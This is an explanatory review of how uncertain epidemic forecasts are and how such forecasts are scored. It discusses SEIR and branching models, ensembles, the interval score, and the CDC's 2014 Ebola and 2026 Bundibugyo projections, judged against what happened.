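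In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) model a population in which a share $x$ keeps its distance, which multiplies transmission by $1 - x$. People switch to whichever behaviour has the higher payoff, and the payoff from keeping one's distance is higher when infections are common. Hong and colleagues estimated the four parameters that describe these payoffs using COVID-19 hospital data from Texas, California, Arizona and Colorado during the first year of the pandemic.

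With 120 days of data, the new model's median forecast error in Texas, California and Arizona was 34 to 56 per cent lower than that of an ordinary seasonal SEIR model over the next 60 days, and 31 to 50 per cent lower over 90 days. In Colorado the two models did about equally well. However, the ordinary model was a weak baseline because it took its transmission rates from earlier research, while the new model could adjust four parameters to the local data. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the fitting.

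The estimated behaviour also depended on how much data was used. With 90 days of data from California, the payoffs implied a single large wave, but with 120 days they implied a series of shrinking waves. In both cases, the forecasts missed the timing and size of the state's second peak. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which different models of behaviour fitted the same data about equally well but implied different reproduction numbers over time. Modellers who add behaviour must therefore also choose how to model it, and the data may not be enough to decide between the options.

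### Why the turning point is so hard to forecast

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that no one can forecast precisely when a growing epidemic will peak.

In their model of a lockdown, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$ (unrelated to the $p$ of the generalized-growth model). As long as few people have been infected, the reproduction number eventually settles at

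$$R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If the reproduction number during lockdown is below 1, cases peak and decline. If it is above 1, cases keep growing, but more slowly than before, until too few susceptible people remain to sustain growth. The curve bends after the lockdown begins in both cases, so the bend does not show that a peak is coming soon.

For Spain, Castro and colleagues estimated $q$ at 0.062 per day and $p$ at 0.007, which gives a final reproduction number of about 2. If $p$ were 0.002 instead, the final reproduction number would be about 0.6. According to the model's equations, the numbers of active cases in these two versions would differ by less than 8 per cent after 18 days of lockdown. After 90 days they would differ by a factor of six, with cases still rising in the first version and falling in the second.

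Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed. The lower edge of the 95 per cent band flattened out, while the upper edge kept growing exponentially. The model gave a 26 per cent probability that the measures then in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove that the 26 per cent estimate was wrong.

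Castro and colleagues also fitted the growing phase of an artificial epidemic with complete, error-free data, and the projections compatible with those data still spread widely, so better data would not have solved the problem. The true parameters led to continued growth, but the fit gave a 3 per cent chance of control. Even after the peak, with data up to 9 May, the estimated date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

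The logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. Both curves level off whatever their parameters are, so a modeller who fits one to the Spanish data will always get a date for the peak. However wide the interval around that date is, it can't include the possibility that the peak never comes, which had a probability of 74 per cent under the lockdown model.

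More detailed models have the same difficulty. CovidSim, a simulation developed at Imperial College London, represents individual people in households, schools and workplaces, and it influenced the British government's decision to suppress COVID-19 in March 2020. It has 940 input parameters. When 19 influential ones vary with an average standard deviation of about 20 per cent of their mean, projected deaths have a standard deviation of 61 per cent of the mean in one policy scenario and 39 per cent in another, roughly three and two times the relative uncertainty of the inputs. The latent period, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before cases isolate produce at least half of the spread. The range of projections still failed to capture the recorded deaths well in either scenario, partly because the simulated epidemics started too slowly. Varying the parameters does not test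 the structure of the code or the policy assumptions, which stayed fixed within each scenario.

### Combining different models

If the data cannot identify the right structure, a modeller can use several and combine their forecasts. (The next section describes how well such combinations have performed.) The method of combining matters. Suppose that the two growth curves in the earlier example forecast 187 and 54 new cases in week 12, each with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Drawing half of the simulated futures from each model gives a combined variance of

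$$\underbrace{\frac{37^2 + 11^2}{2}}_{\text{within the models}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{187 - 54}{2}\right)^2}_{\text{between the models}}$$

The combined standard deviation is about 72 cases, and about 85 per cent of the variance comes from the difference between the models. If the modeller instead averages the upper ends of the two intervals and the lower ends separately, the resulting band has a standard deviation of only about 24 cases. It is centred on 120 cases, which is unlikely under both models, and it no longer reflects the difference between them.

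The early reports are little help in deciding how much weight to give each model. In this example, four weeks of perfectly reported cases would typically change equal weights to about 52 and 48 per cent. The modeller therefore sets the weights by judgement, and also chooses which models to include.

Combining models also fails to remove errors that they share. If $M$ models have errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $c$ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the average forecast's error is

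$$\sigma\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{M}}$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by only about a quarter, and averaging more models always reduces it by less than 30 per cent.

The four renewal models that Green and colleagues compared treat future $R_t$ differently, but they all assume that the distribution of times between one infection and the next stays fixed throughout the outbreak. In the realistic networks that distribution changes, because one-time partners cause most of the early infections and recurrent partners cause a larger share of the later ones.

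The Ebola fits by King and colleagues all assumed that transmission would stay constant, so even combining the four fits for Liberia would have projected rapid growth. Cases declined instead, and only a model in which transmission could change would have included that decline in its uncertainty band.

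## Forecasts scored against what happened

Liberia's cases fell, so a forecast of rapid growth would have been wrong, but one miss says little about whether a forecaster's intervals are the right width. Even good 95 per cent intervals miss about one outcome in twenty, and an interval of the wrong width can still contain the outcome by luck. Judging the intervals requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes, using a scoring rule.

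### How to score an interval

Coverage is the simplest score, but useless forecasts can achieve the target coverage. For example, a forecaster who gives a range from zero to the entire population in nineteen weeks out of twenty, and a range of impossible values in the twentieth, has exactly 95 per cent coverage. Evaluators therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the forecast ranges are, regardless of what happened.

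The interval score combines the two. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the formula for an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$. If the outcome is $y$, the score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for every case by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 95 per cent interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the penalty is 40 points per case.

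In an earlier example, the central projection was 1,000 cases eight weeks ahead, with a narrow band from 930 to 1,073 and a wide one from 625 to 1,600. If 1,400 cases occur, the narrow band scores 143 + 40 × 327, or 13,223, and the wide one scores 975. If 1,000 occur, the narrow band scores 143 and the wide one still scores 975. The narrow band would have to contain the outcome about 15 times to make up for one such miss.

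The weighted interval score extends this to several intervals and the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_k/2$ cancel the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the penalties, so the result is in cases and a forecast without a band scores its plain error. With the median and the 95 per cent interval alone ($K=1$), the example gives:

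| Cases that arrive | Narrow band | Wide band | No band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 354 | 150 | 400 |

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams during the pandemic and asked for the median and eleven intervals, with nominal coverage from 10 to 98 per cent. The weighted interval score is a proper score, so forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

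Two proper scores can disagree about which forecast was better. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual number was 190. The weighted interval scores are 105.3 and 88.9 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). Lower is better, so the second forecast scores better because it was closer. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, favours the first, whose longer tail made 190 slightly more probable. Bracher and colleagues prefer the score that rewards closeness, since a hospital that prepared for the upper end of the second forecast would have had more beds. They concede that the logarithmic score may be more suitable when a single badly misjudged forecast has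 severe consequences.

They also advise averaging the scores separately for each forecast horizon, because the large errors at long horizons can dominate a combined average. This matters most for forecasts of running totals, in which errors accumulate.

### The published Ebola models

By September 2015, researchers had published at least 66 modelling studies of the West African Ebola epidemic. Chretien, Riley and George (2015) compared their results in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*. Sixteen estimates of $R_0$ for a single country used case data and came with a 95 per cent interval. Eleven of these, from five publications, used cumulative counts, and five, from three publications, used new cases, usually weekly. The median interval was about 85 per cent narrower for the estimates based on cumulative counts.

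That makes the intervals between six and seven times narrower, the same factor as in the constant-incidence example. The match is probably a coincidence. When King and colleagues changed only the data, Liberia's interval shrank by 60 per cent. The published models also differed in country, date, assumptions and fitting method, and some of the 85 per cent probably comes from those differences. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of estimates, because estimates in the same publication tend to share a method. The review also found narrower intervals for deterministic methods, but every deterministic result came from a single study.

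The comparison measures the width of the intervals, not their coverage, but it shows that the effect found in simulations also appears in published work.

The review checked forecasts of case numbers against later WHO reports. Of 22 models that assumed no response beyond the measures already in place, 18 forecast too many cases. If each forecast had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, 18 or more would be too high about once in 460 tries. But all 22 forecasts were about the same epidemic, which slowed as the response grew, so they are closer to one observation than to 22. They were also partly projections of what would happen if the response did not grow, and it did.

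Chretien and colleagues then used a regression to separate several influences on the percentage error of the forecasts:

- Each additional week of forecast horizon raised the error by 29 per cent. If these increases compound, an eight-week forecast has about six times the error of a one-week forecast.
- Each week later in the outbreak that modellers made the forecast lowered the error by 14 per cent.
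- Models that damped future growth, for example with a decay term or uneven contacts between places, had 90 per cent lower error.

The country and the number of parameters had no statistically significant effect.

The figure for damping comes from a small set of forecasts for an epidemic that people brought under control. Slowing the projected growth for any reason would have moved the forecasts closer to the outcome. If the response had failed, the same damping could have made them far too low.

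### How quickly calibration decays

*Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) scores forecasts from the same Ebola epidemic for Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes the capital, Freetown. The team had published weekly forecasts from late November 2014, and their model had helped to plan the number of hospital beds in the area. The scored forecasts start from those made with the model fits for August.

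They used a stochastic SEIR model whose transmission rate drifted randomly from day to day. It could therefore represent shared shocks, which King and colleagues' model left out.

Funk and colleagues tested calibration by finding the percentile of each forecast where the actual count fell. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the outcomes should spread evenly over the percentiles, with as many between the 10th and 20th as between the 50th and 60th. They tested for this evenness and treated p-values of 0.1 or more as no evidence of poor calibration and values of 0.01 or less as good evidence of it.

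The table compares three simpler methods with the best of 16 ways of running the fitted model forward, at one, two and three weeks ahead. Spread is measured in cases and is similar to a standard deviation. The last column gives the ranked probability score, which the weighted interval score approximates. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Calibration p-value | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
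| SEIR with drifting transmission | 0.26, 0.14, 0.03 | 91, 150, 230 | 31, 50, 81 |
| Deterministic SEIR with constant transmission | 0.03, <0.01, <0.01 | 340, 400, 490 | 97, 120, 160 |
| Statistical time series | 0.10, 0.03, 0.02 | 61, 77, 90 | 31, 43, 53 |
| No change in cases | <0.01, <0.01, <0.01 | 41, 42, 44 | 35, 48, 60 |

All 16 variants were poorly calibrated four weeks ahead. At the time, Funk and colleagues had published forecasts for at most three weeks ahead because they considered longer forecasts inappropriate.

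One week ahead, the deterministic model's forecasts were nearly four times as spread out as those of the best model, but they were still poorly calibrated because they were centred in the wrong place. The model had a constant transmission rate, so it could not reproduce the epidemic's downturn. The fitting method probably treated the mismatch as reporting noise, which would have widened the forecasts.

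On score alone, the simple time series model did better than the SEIR model from two weeks ahead, and by three weeks a forecast of no change did too. Funk and colleagues recommend checking calibration first and comparing scores only among the methods that pass. At two weeks, only the SEIR model passes. Their rule makes sense for an official who wants to know the chance of needing more than a certain number of beds, but less sense for someone who just needs a number close to the truth.

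The comparison of the 16 variants is evidence against the view that more randomness makes better intervals. All eight variants that included randomness in future transmission and reporting were miscalibrated at every horizon, including the one that Funk and colleagues had published during the epidemic. The two best variants left this randomness out of their projections.

However, all 16 variants started from the same stochastic fit, which was already very uncertain. Its 90 per cent interval for the reproduction number in early November, for example, ran from 0.4 to 3.7. Adding more noise to this wide range of starting points may have made the bands too wide, although the p-values do not show whether they were too wide or too narrow.

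Each of these horizons had only 21 to 24 forecasts, so a p-value of 0.26 is weak evidence of good calibration. Funk and colleagues also picked the best variant in hindsight, which makes it look better, though they found that the ranking of variants had changed little since early in the epidemic. They could have noticed the problem at the time if they had been scoring their forecasts.

The SEIR forecasts also became more biased the further ahead they went. On average, the outcome fell near the 44th percentile of the forecast one week ahead and near the 28th five weeks ahead. Funk and colleagues attribute this to the model, which let the logarithm of the transmission rate drift, allowing very high values, and assumed no downward trend, although transmission fell throughout the epidemic.

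### Forecasting invented epidemics

A real epidemic happens only once, so forecasters can't find out how they would have done with better data or a weaker response. The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge, which the US National Institutes of Health helped organise in late 2015, used four synthetic outbreaks instead. A detailed simulation of households in Liberia produced the outbreaks, and the organisers added reporting errors. Control measures ended three of the outbreaks but were too weak to end the fourth.

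In *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018), eight teams received data at five points in each outbreak and forecast weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. The teams did not see one another's forecasts, though the organisers shared charts of the combined forecast. The organisers asked for 50 per cent intervals, which on average contained only 38.6 per cent of the outcomes.

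Two simple curve-fitting models gave the narrowest intervals, at about 10 per cent of the central forecast. A stochastic SEIR model with a drifting transmission rate, much like the one for Western Area, gave the widest, at about 160 per cent. It was one of the two best calibrated models, even though its central forecasts were among the least accurate. The deterministic SEIR model's central forecasts were among the better ones, but its team supplied no intervals.

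More complex models were not more accurate. One of the best models had only two parameters, as did the worst, a logistic curve fitted to the whole outbreak. The two most accurate models let the reproduction number drift at random with a trend, and their teams fitted them only to recent weeks.

For weekly cases, these were the average errors as a percentage of the true number:

| Forecast | Average error |
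|---|---|
| Average of the models, weighted by past accuracy | 27% |
| Simple average of the models | 30% |
| Typical single model (median) | 40% |
| Statistical time series | 57% |

Viboud and colleagues also tested the simulation that had generated the outbreaks. People who didn't know its true settings refitted it to the noisy data, and its error was still 24 per cent. So most of the error in the best combined forecast would have remained even with the right model structure, because of noise in the data, chance in transmission and the difficulty of fitting.

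In the uncontrolled outbreak, noise made reported cases appear to turn down at the fourth forecast point, and most models treated this as a real fall in transmission. Cases kept rising, and no model captured the rise, including the one that had generated the data. The median error in the timing of the peak was 8 weeks for this outbreak and zero for the other three. Optimistic models did best in West Africa, but here every model was too optimistic and forecast a smaller epidemic than occurred.

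Synthetic outbreaks let organisers vary the quality of the data, but four outbreaks are a small sample. Each was also a single run of a random simulation, so the teams could have ranked differently in another run with the same settings.

### A peak that had already passed

A turning point can also be hard to see in real data. In November 2017, diphtheria, a bacterial infection of the airways, began to spread in camps for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* (Finger, Funk and colleagues, 2019) describes forecasts for Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran a treatment centre there. The modellers used a deterministic SEIR model with three age groups and two camps. They fitted it to reported new cases, assuming negative binomial noise.

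The first forecast, made on 12 December, predicted that cases in Balukhali camp would peak on 19 December, with 303 cases that day and a 95 per cent interval from 122 to 599. Only 54 cases occurred there that day. The outbreak had already peaked on 10 December, two days before the forecast.

The error began with the data. Patients who fell ill in the last few days had often not yet reached the centre, so the modellers scaled up the recent counts using the delays they had seen so far. But the delays had become much shorter as the outbreak grew, so the correction was too large. The modellers had also assumed that about 10 per cent of infections appeared as cases. Without that assumption, the model would have estimated that the peak had passed, but largely because of the last data point, which everyone knew was unreliable and a cautious modeller could reasonably have ignored.

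Later forecasts of total cases up to the end of the year did better:

| Date of forecast | Central forecast | 95 per cent interval | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | 912 | 367–2,183 | 616 |
| 26 December | 270 | 124–583 | 252 |

Both intervals contained the outcome, but the upper end of the first is about six times the lower end. These forecasts come from the final version of the model, which Finger and colleagues evaluated on the data available at each date. Médecins Sans Frontières received somewhat different forecasts because the modellers kept improving the model during the outbreak.

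The first forecast also implied a need for 316 hospital beds, with an interval from 197 to 499. Médecins Sans Frontières provided 100 and never ran out of beds, because it treated mild cases outside the hospital. The forecast contributed to a decision that worked, even though it was much too high.

Nishiura (2011), in *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, found a similar difference between early and late forecasts of pandemic influenza in Japan. Forecasts made before the peak depended heavily on whether the parameter estimates were good. For forecasts made at and after the peak, all the later observations fell within the bounds. The method took the outermost limits from 1,000 combinations of parameter values, so the bounds were wider than an ordinary 95 per cent interval and full coverage is less impressive than it would be for such an interval.

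### Millions of COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 pandemic produced far more forecasts than any earlier outbreak. Johansson evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US cases one to four weeks ahead, which 24 teams submitted between August 2020 and December 2021. Most teams did better than a simple baseline, and combined forecasts did best. Forecasts for states were generally better than those for counties. As noted earlier, fewer than 50 per cent of observed case counts fell within the 95 per cent intervals at times. This happened while cases were growing in the winter wave of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. A timeline in Johansson's appendix shows that the organisers paused public communication of the case forecasts during the study period.

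Average coverage over a whole epidemic can hide failures in the weeks when cases are rising fast. Suppose that intervals have 45 per cent coverage in those weeks, which make up a fifth of the total, and 98 per cent in the rest. Overall coverage is then 87 per cent, which looks like a mild shortfall, even though the intervals miss more than half the time in the weeks when a hospital needs them.

The 9.7 million forecasts are not independent, because a new variant can raise cases in many states at once and make all the teams' forecasts wrong at the same time. The evidence on how intervals perform during rapid growth comes mainly from three waves in one country. Still, the failure is hard to dismiss because it recurred in all three waves.

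### Combining forecasts

Studies have found fairly consistently that combining models improves forecasts, though recent work qualifies this. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* describes the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 countries. Funk (2026) used the hub's data in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* to examine which models organisers should include in an ensemble, or combined forecast. Adding models made the ensemble more accurate and more stable. Choosing models by their past performance gave no particular advantage, and the diversity of the models had no clear effect.

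The formula given earlier for averaging models with correlated errors helps explain why a moderate number of models is enough. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models reduces the typical error by 18 per cent, most of the reduction that ten models give. The result on diversity is more surprising, since the formula implies that less correlated errors should make the average more accurate. Perhaps unusual models are often less accurate, which would cancel the benefit.

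*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluated eight models' forecasts of visits to general practitioners for respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models did better than simple benchmarks. The ensemble was among the best but did not consistently beat the individual models.

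Many of the German models made the familiar mistake of predicting too flat a winter wave and too early a decline. For severe infections, for example, they predicted a downturn in late January, but the peak came in mid-February. These illnesses return every winter, so forecasters had years of past data. Forecasters of a new disease have no earlier seasons to learn from, so they can hardly expect to time a peak better.

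Evidence from outbreaks of less familiar diseases is much thinner. For mpox in Germany in 2022–23, *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* found that an ensemble had the best coverage, with 89.7 per cent of outcomes falling inside its 95 per cent intervals, but a different model had the lowest weighted interval scores. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* compared models with human experts on data from the epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. They performed about equally well overall, though the experts were slightly more inclined to predict that a small number of cases would persist.

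### One score for many choices

A forecast's score depends on everything that went into it, including the equations, the fitting method, the corrections for late reports and the judgement of the people involved. Scoring is therefore a fair test for an official deciding whether to trust a team, but a poor way to find out whether one choice, such as fitting weekly counts instead of running totals, improved the forecast. In Bangladesh, replacing the deterministic model with a stochastic one would not have corrected the overestimated recent counts.

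Researchers can isolate the effect of one modelling choice by designing the comparison so that the models otherwise match. Green and colleagues gave their four renewal models the same observation model and the same prior distributions for shared parameters, so the differences in score came from the assumption about how the reproduction number would change. They also split the scores into parts for forecasting too high, forecasting too low and being too spread out. They warn that single epidemics provide too few trajectories to compare methods reliably, so they added simulated ones.

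Standard scores also don't account for how a forecast will be used. If a hospital has 100 free beds, forecasting 20 patients when 50 arrive matters little, but forecasting 90 when 120 arrive matters a great deal, because the hospital runs out of beds. Both errors are 30 patients and, in forecasts without an uncertainty band, get the same score. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose a version of the weighted interval score with a threshold that depends on the forecast's use. Someone has to choose that threshold, though, and different users would choose differently.

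The forecasts that researchers can score are also a selected sample. Chretien and colleagues could include only published work, and they knew of modellers who had advised the Ebola response without publishing anything. The typical forecasting paper in their review appeared 50 days after the last data it used, so its authors could often have seen whether a forecast for the next few weeks was right before publishing it. Funk and colleagues had saved complete forecasts only for Western Area, so they couldn't evaluate forecasts for the other districts.

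Registering a study in advance removes much of the freedom to choose how to score forecasts after seeing the results. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed 13 teams for ten weeks from October 2020, under an evaluation plan published beforehand. Although all the teams were forecasting the same two epidemics, their forecasts differed considerably in both width and central values. The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had good coverage but did not clearly beat the single models.

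Forecast hubs offer similar protection because they record every forecast with its date, but they take time to set up. The US evaluation begins in August 2020, months after the first wave, and the German and Polish study begins in October. Hubs now also cover ordinary winter illnesses. RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, collects forecasts for 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers its first two winters. If a hub is already running when a new disease appears, its organisers could start collecting forecasts within weeks. Until that happens, the best records of how well intervals perform will mostly leave out the first weeks of an outbreak, when data are scarcest.

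## Two Ebola projections and what happened: West Africa 2014 and Congo 2026

Early in an outbreak, governments usually rely on projections from a few agencies, which assume conditions that may never hold. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published two prominent projections for Ebola. In September 2014 it projected up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and in June 2026 it published twelve scenarios for an outbreak centred in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Reported cases in West Africa stayed far below the 2014 figure, but judging how accurate the 2026 scenarios were depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

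### A spreadsheet for West Africa

The 1.4 million figure comes from Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They used EbolaResponse, a deterministic model in an Excel spreadsheet. Infected people incubate the virus for about six days on average and are then infectious for six days. The model divides infectious patients into three groups:

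| Where the patient is | People infected per day | People infected in total |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Home or community setting with reduced risk and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Home without effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 |

In late August, the model for Liberia had 10 per cent of patients in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. The average patient therefore infected

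$$0.10 \times 0.12 + 0.08 \times 0.18 + 0.82 \times 1.8 \approx 1.5$$

people, enough for cases to double in a little over two weeks.

Meltzer and colleagues fitted the model by hand to WHO's cumulative case counts up to 28 August. They adjusted the daily risks, the share of patients in each group and the number of infected people arriving from elsewhere, and judged the fit by eye. The fitted model gave 1,552 cases for Liberia, where WHO had reported 1,550, and 1,112 for Sierra Leone, where WHO had reported 1,117. The Liberian fit included 80 imported cases, spread over eight ten-day periods. Because the model had so many adjustable numbers and cumulative counts form a smooth curve, a close match is only weak evidence that the model is right.

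They also compared the model's case totals with reports that arrived after the fit. The total was 9 per cent too high for Liberia by 9 September and 7 per cent too low for Sierra Leone by 13 September. These errors look small because the totals include cases already in the fitted data. For new cases since the end of August, the model was 24 per cent too high for Liberia and 22 per cent too low for Sierra Leone after only about two weeks, and the longest projection ran for another four months.

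### How 550,000 became 1.4 million

The model projected that, if nothing changed, the two countries would report about 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues then multiplied the case counts by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases and refitted the model, which raised the projections to 21,000 and 1.4 million. The 1.4 million cases would be about 13 per cent of the two countries' population.

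The factor of 2.5 came from comparing predicted and estimated hospital bed use on a single day. The model predicted that Ebola patients in Liberia would occupy 143 beds on 28 August, but experts put the number at 320. The ratio is 2.2, not 2.5, and would have given about 1.2 million cases. The prediction also relied on assumptions about how many patients reach a hospital and how long they stay, adapted from an earlier outbreak in Uganda. If patients in Liberia stayed longer than assumed, they would occupy more beds than predicted even if every case had been reported.

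Fitting to running totals makes intervals too narrow, but this projection had no interval. Meltzer and colleagues treated the gap between the corrected and uncorrected figures as the potential range of uncertainty. That range accounts only for uncounted cases and leaves out uncertainty about growth, which matters more over such a long period. They estimated that cases in Liberia doubled every 15 to 20 days. Over the 144 days to 20 January, doubling every 15 days gives a total more than five times as large as doubling every 20 days. In their list of limitations, they suggest that projections of about three months might be more appropriate.

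AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* put the total at about 21,000 cases by mid-January and described the 1.4 million estimate as 65 times too high. That comparison is unfair because only the 1.4 million included unreported cases. The projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 26 times too high. The actual overshoot was somewhat larger, since the 21,000 included cases in Guinea, which the projection left out. Most other models also overestimated the epidemic's size, as Chowell et al. (2017) note, though few by this much.

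### Did the response make the difference?

The CDC defended the 1.4 million figure as a projection of what would happen without further action. Martin Meltzer, who led the work, said in Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted* that the projections assumed no further interventions and no change in behaviour: "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong." CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), published with the projection, called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". The report's abstract did not mention the 1.4 million and described the higher projections as very unlikely if the promised help arrived quickly and continued.

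The same report also modelled a response. In one scenario for Liberia, the share of patients in the two safer groups began to rise on 24 August and reached 70 per cent by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. The numbers in the table above imply that the average patient infects fewer than one other person once just under half of patients are in the safer groups. The 70 per cent target was well above that threshold, and at that level the epidemic in the model shrank about as fast as it had grown.

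There is some evidence that Liberia passed the tipping point. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues cite a CDC analysis of the period from 23 September to 31 October. It estimated that having about 20 per cent of patients in treatment units and another 35 per cent in community care centres or similar settings prevented 9,097 cases. With those shares, the average patient in the 2014 model infects about 0.9 people, so the model that projected 550,000 cases without a response also implies a decline with roughly the response Liberia received. The CDC analysis shares authors with the original projection, so it is not independent support.

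The timing fits the defence less well. Liberia's weekly reported cases had already peaked at 410 in mid-September, or about 59 a day, although late reporting may explain part of the later drop. In another of the CDC's scenarios, in which isolation began to increase on 23 September, Liberia's epidemic peaked at 1,335 cases a day, without correcting for under-reporting. Meltzer and colleagues later quoted an assessment that the predictions closely matched the epidemic's course after effective intervention. The model correctly projected that cases would fall with enough isolation, but the peak in this scenario was more than twenty times too high.

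A more basic weakness of the defence is that the projection assumed people would go on caring for the sick and burying the dead as before. Families who watch their neighbours die are likely to become more careful even without foreign help. The difference of roughly 529,000 cases between the projection and the outcome therefore cannot measure what the response achieved, since some of that difference would have existed without it.

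A projection's usefulness is separate from its accuracy. Meltzer and colleagues say that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the projection, and by March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. However, the 2014 report mentions that governments had already announced commitments, so the projection cannot have caused all of the response. Meltzer told an AP reporter, "I am not sorry," but Aaron King, whose refits of the same epidemic appear earlier, told the same reporter that dire predictions that don't come true damage public health's credibility.

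### Twelve scenarios for Congo

On 15 May 2026, the health ministries of Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or drug. Three weeks later, Mooring and colleagues at the CDC published scenarios for the following months. They used a branching process, in five steps:

1. Start with one person infected by an animal. Draw values for $R_0$, the strength of superspreading, the time between infections and the share of patients who die.
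2. Draw at random how many people each case infects and when, and repeat this for the new cases.
3. Keep the simulated outbreak only if it had its first death by 24 April and reached a chosen number of deaths by 24 May. Continue until there are 500 such outbreaks.
4. From 24 May, isolate a fixed share of people with symptoms, after an average delay of two days. Isolated patients infect nobody.
5. Count the cases and deaths up to 22 August.

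Congo had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths by 24 May. Mooring and colleagues did not know how many people had died, so they used death tolls of 50, 100 and 200. They combined each toll with isolation of 20, 50, 70 or 95 per cent of patients, which made twelve scenarios.

With 50 assumed deaths in May and 20 per cent isolation, 65 per cent of the simulated outbreaks reached at least 20,000 cases. That share fell to 17 per cent with 50 per cent isolation and to 1 per cent with 70 per cent isolation. At 70 per cent isolation, 94 per cent of outbreaks stayed below 10,000 cases. Assuming more deaths in May produced larger simulated outbreaks, because more of the spread had happened before isolation began. With 200 deaths, 42 per cent of outbreaks reached 10,000 cases even with 70 per cent isolation.

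These scenarios improved on the 2014 projection by covering three months instead of nearly five, giving probabilities, and showing separately what a better or worse response would do. They still assumed that people would not change their behaviour to avoid infection, which Mooring and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Matching one total instead of a series

The CDC used cumulative data again in 2026 but avoided the main statistical problem with it. Fitting a model to a series of totals as if their errors were independent counts an early miscount again in every later total. The CDC's model only had to match the total on 24 May, so any miscount was used once. Mooring and colleagues also tried totals that differed by a factor of four, to allow for error in that number.

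However, a single death total contains almost no information about how fast an outbreak spread. A slow outbreak that began in January and a fast one that began in late February can both cause 50 deaths by 24 May. The median $R_0$ after calibration to 50 deaths was 2.51, almost the same as before. The growth in the scenarios therefore came mainly from assumptions based on earlier outbreaks. *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, a supplement to the scenarios, cites published estimates for Ebola in general and notes that they vary widely.

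The middle half of the calibrated $R_0$ values ran from 2.27 to 2.82. The time from one infection to the next averaged about 15 days, so the 90-day projection covered about six generations. Over six generations, an $R_0$ of 2.82 produces an outbreak about 3.7 times as large as an $R_0$ of 2.27. The simulations included this spread, but including it would not correct the projections if the whole range was too high.

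The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) made that criticism, among others, in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread*, published on 17 June 2026. It noted that an earlier outbreak of the same virus in Congo had an estimated $R_0$ of 1.37 (interval 0.85 to 2.02) and concluded that the CDC might be overestimating the number of infections. The value of $R_0$ also affects how many patients must be isolated to stop growth. If isolation is immediate and perfect, the required share is $1 - 1/R_0$, which is 60 per cent for an $R_0$ of 2.51 and 27 per cent for 1.37.

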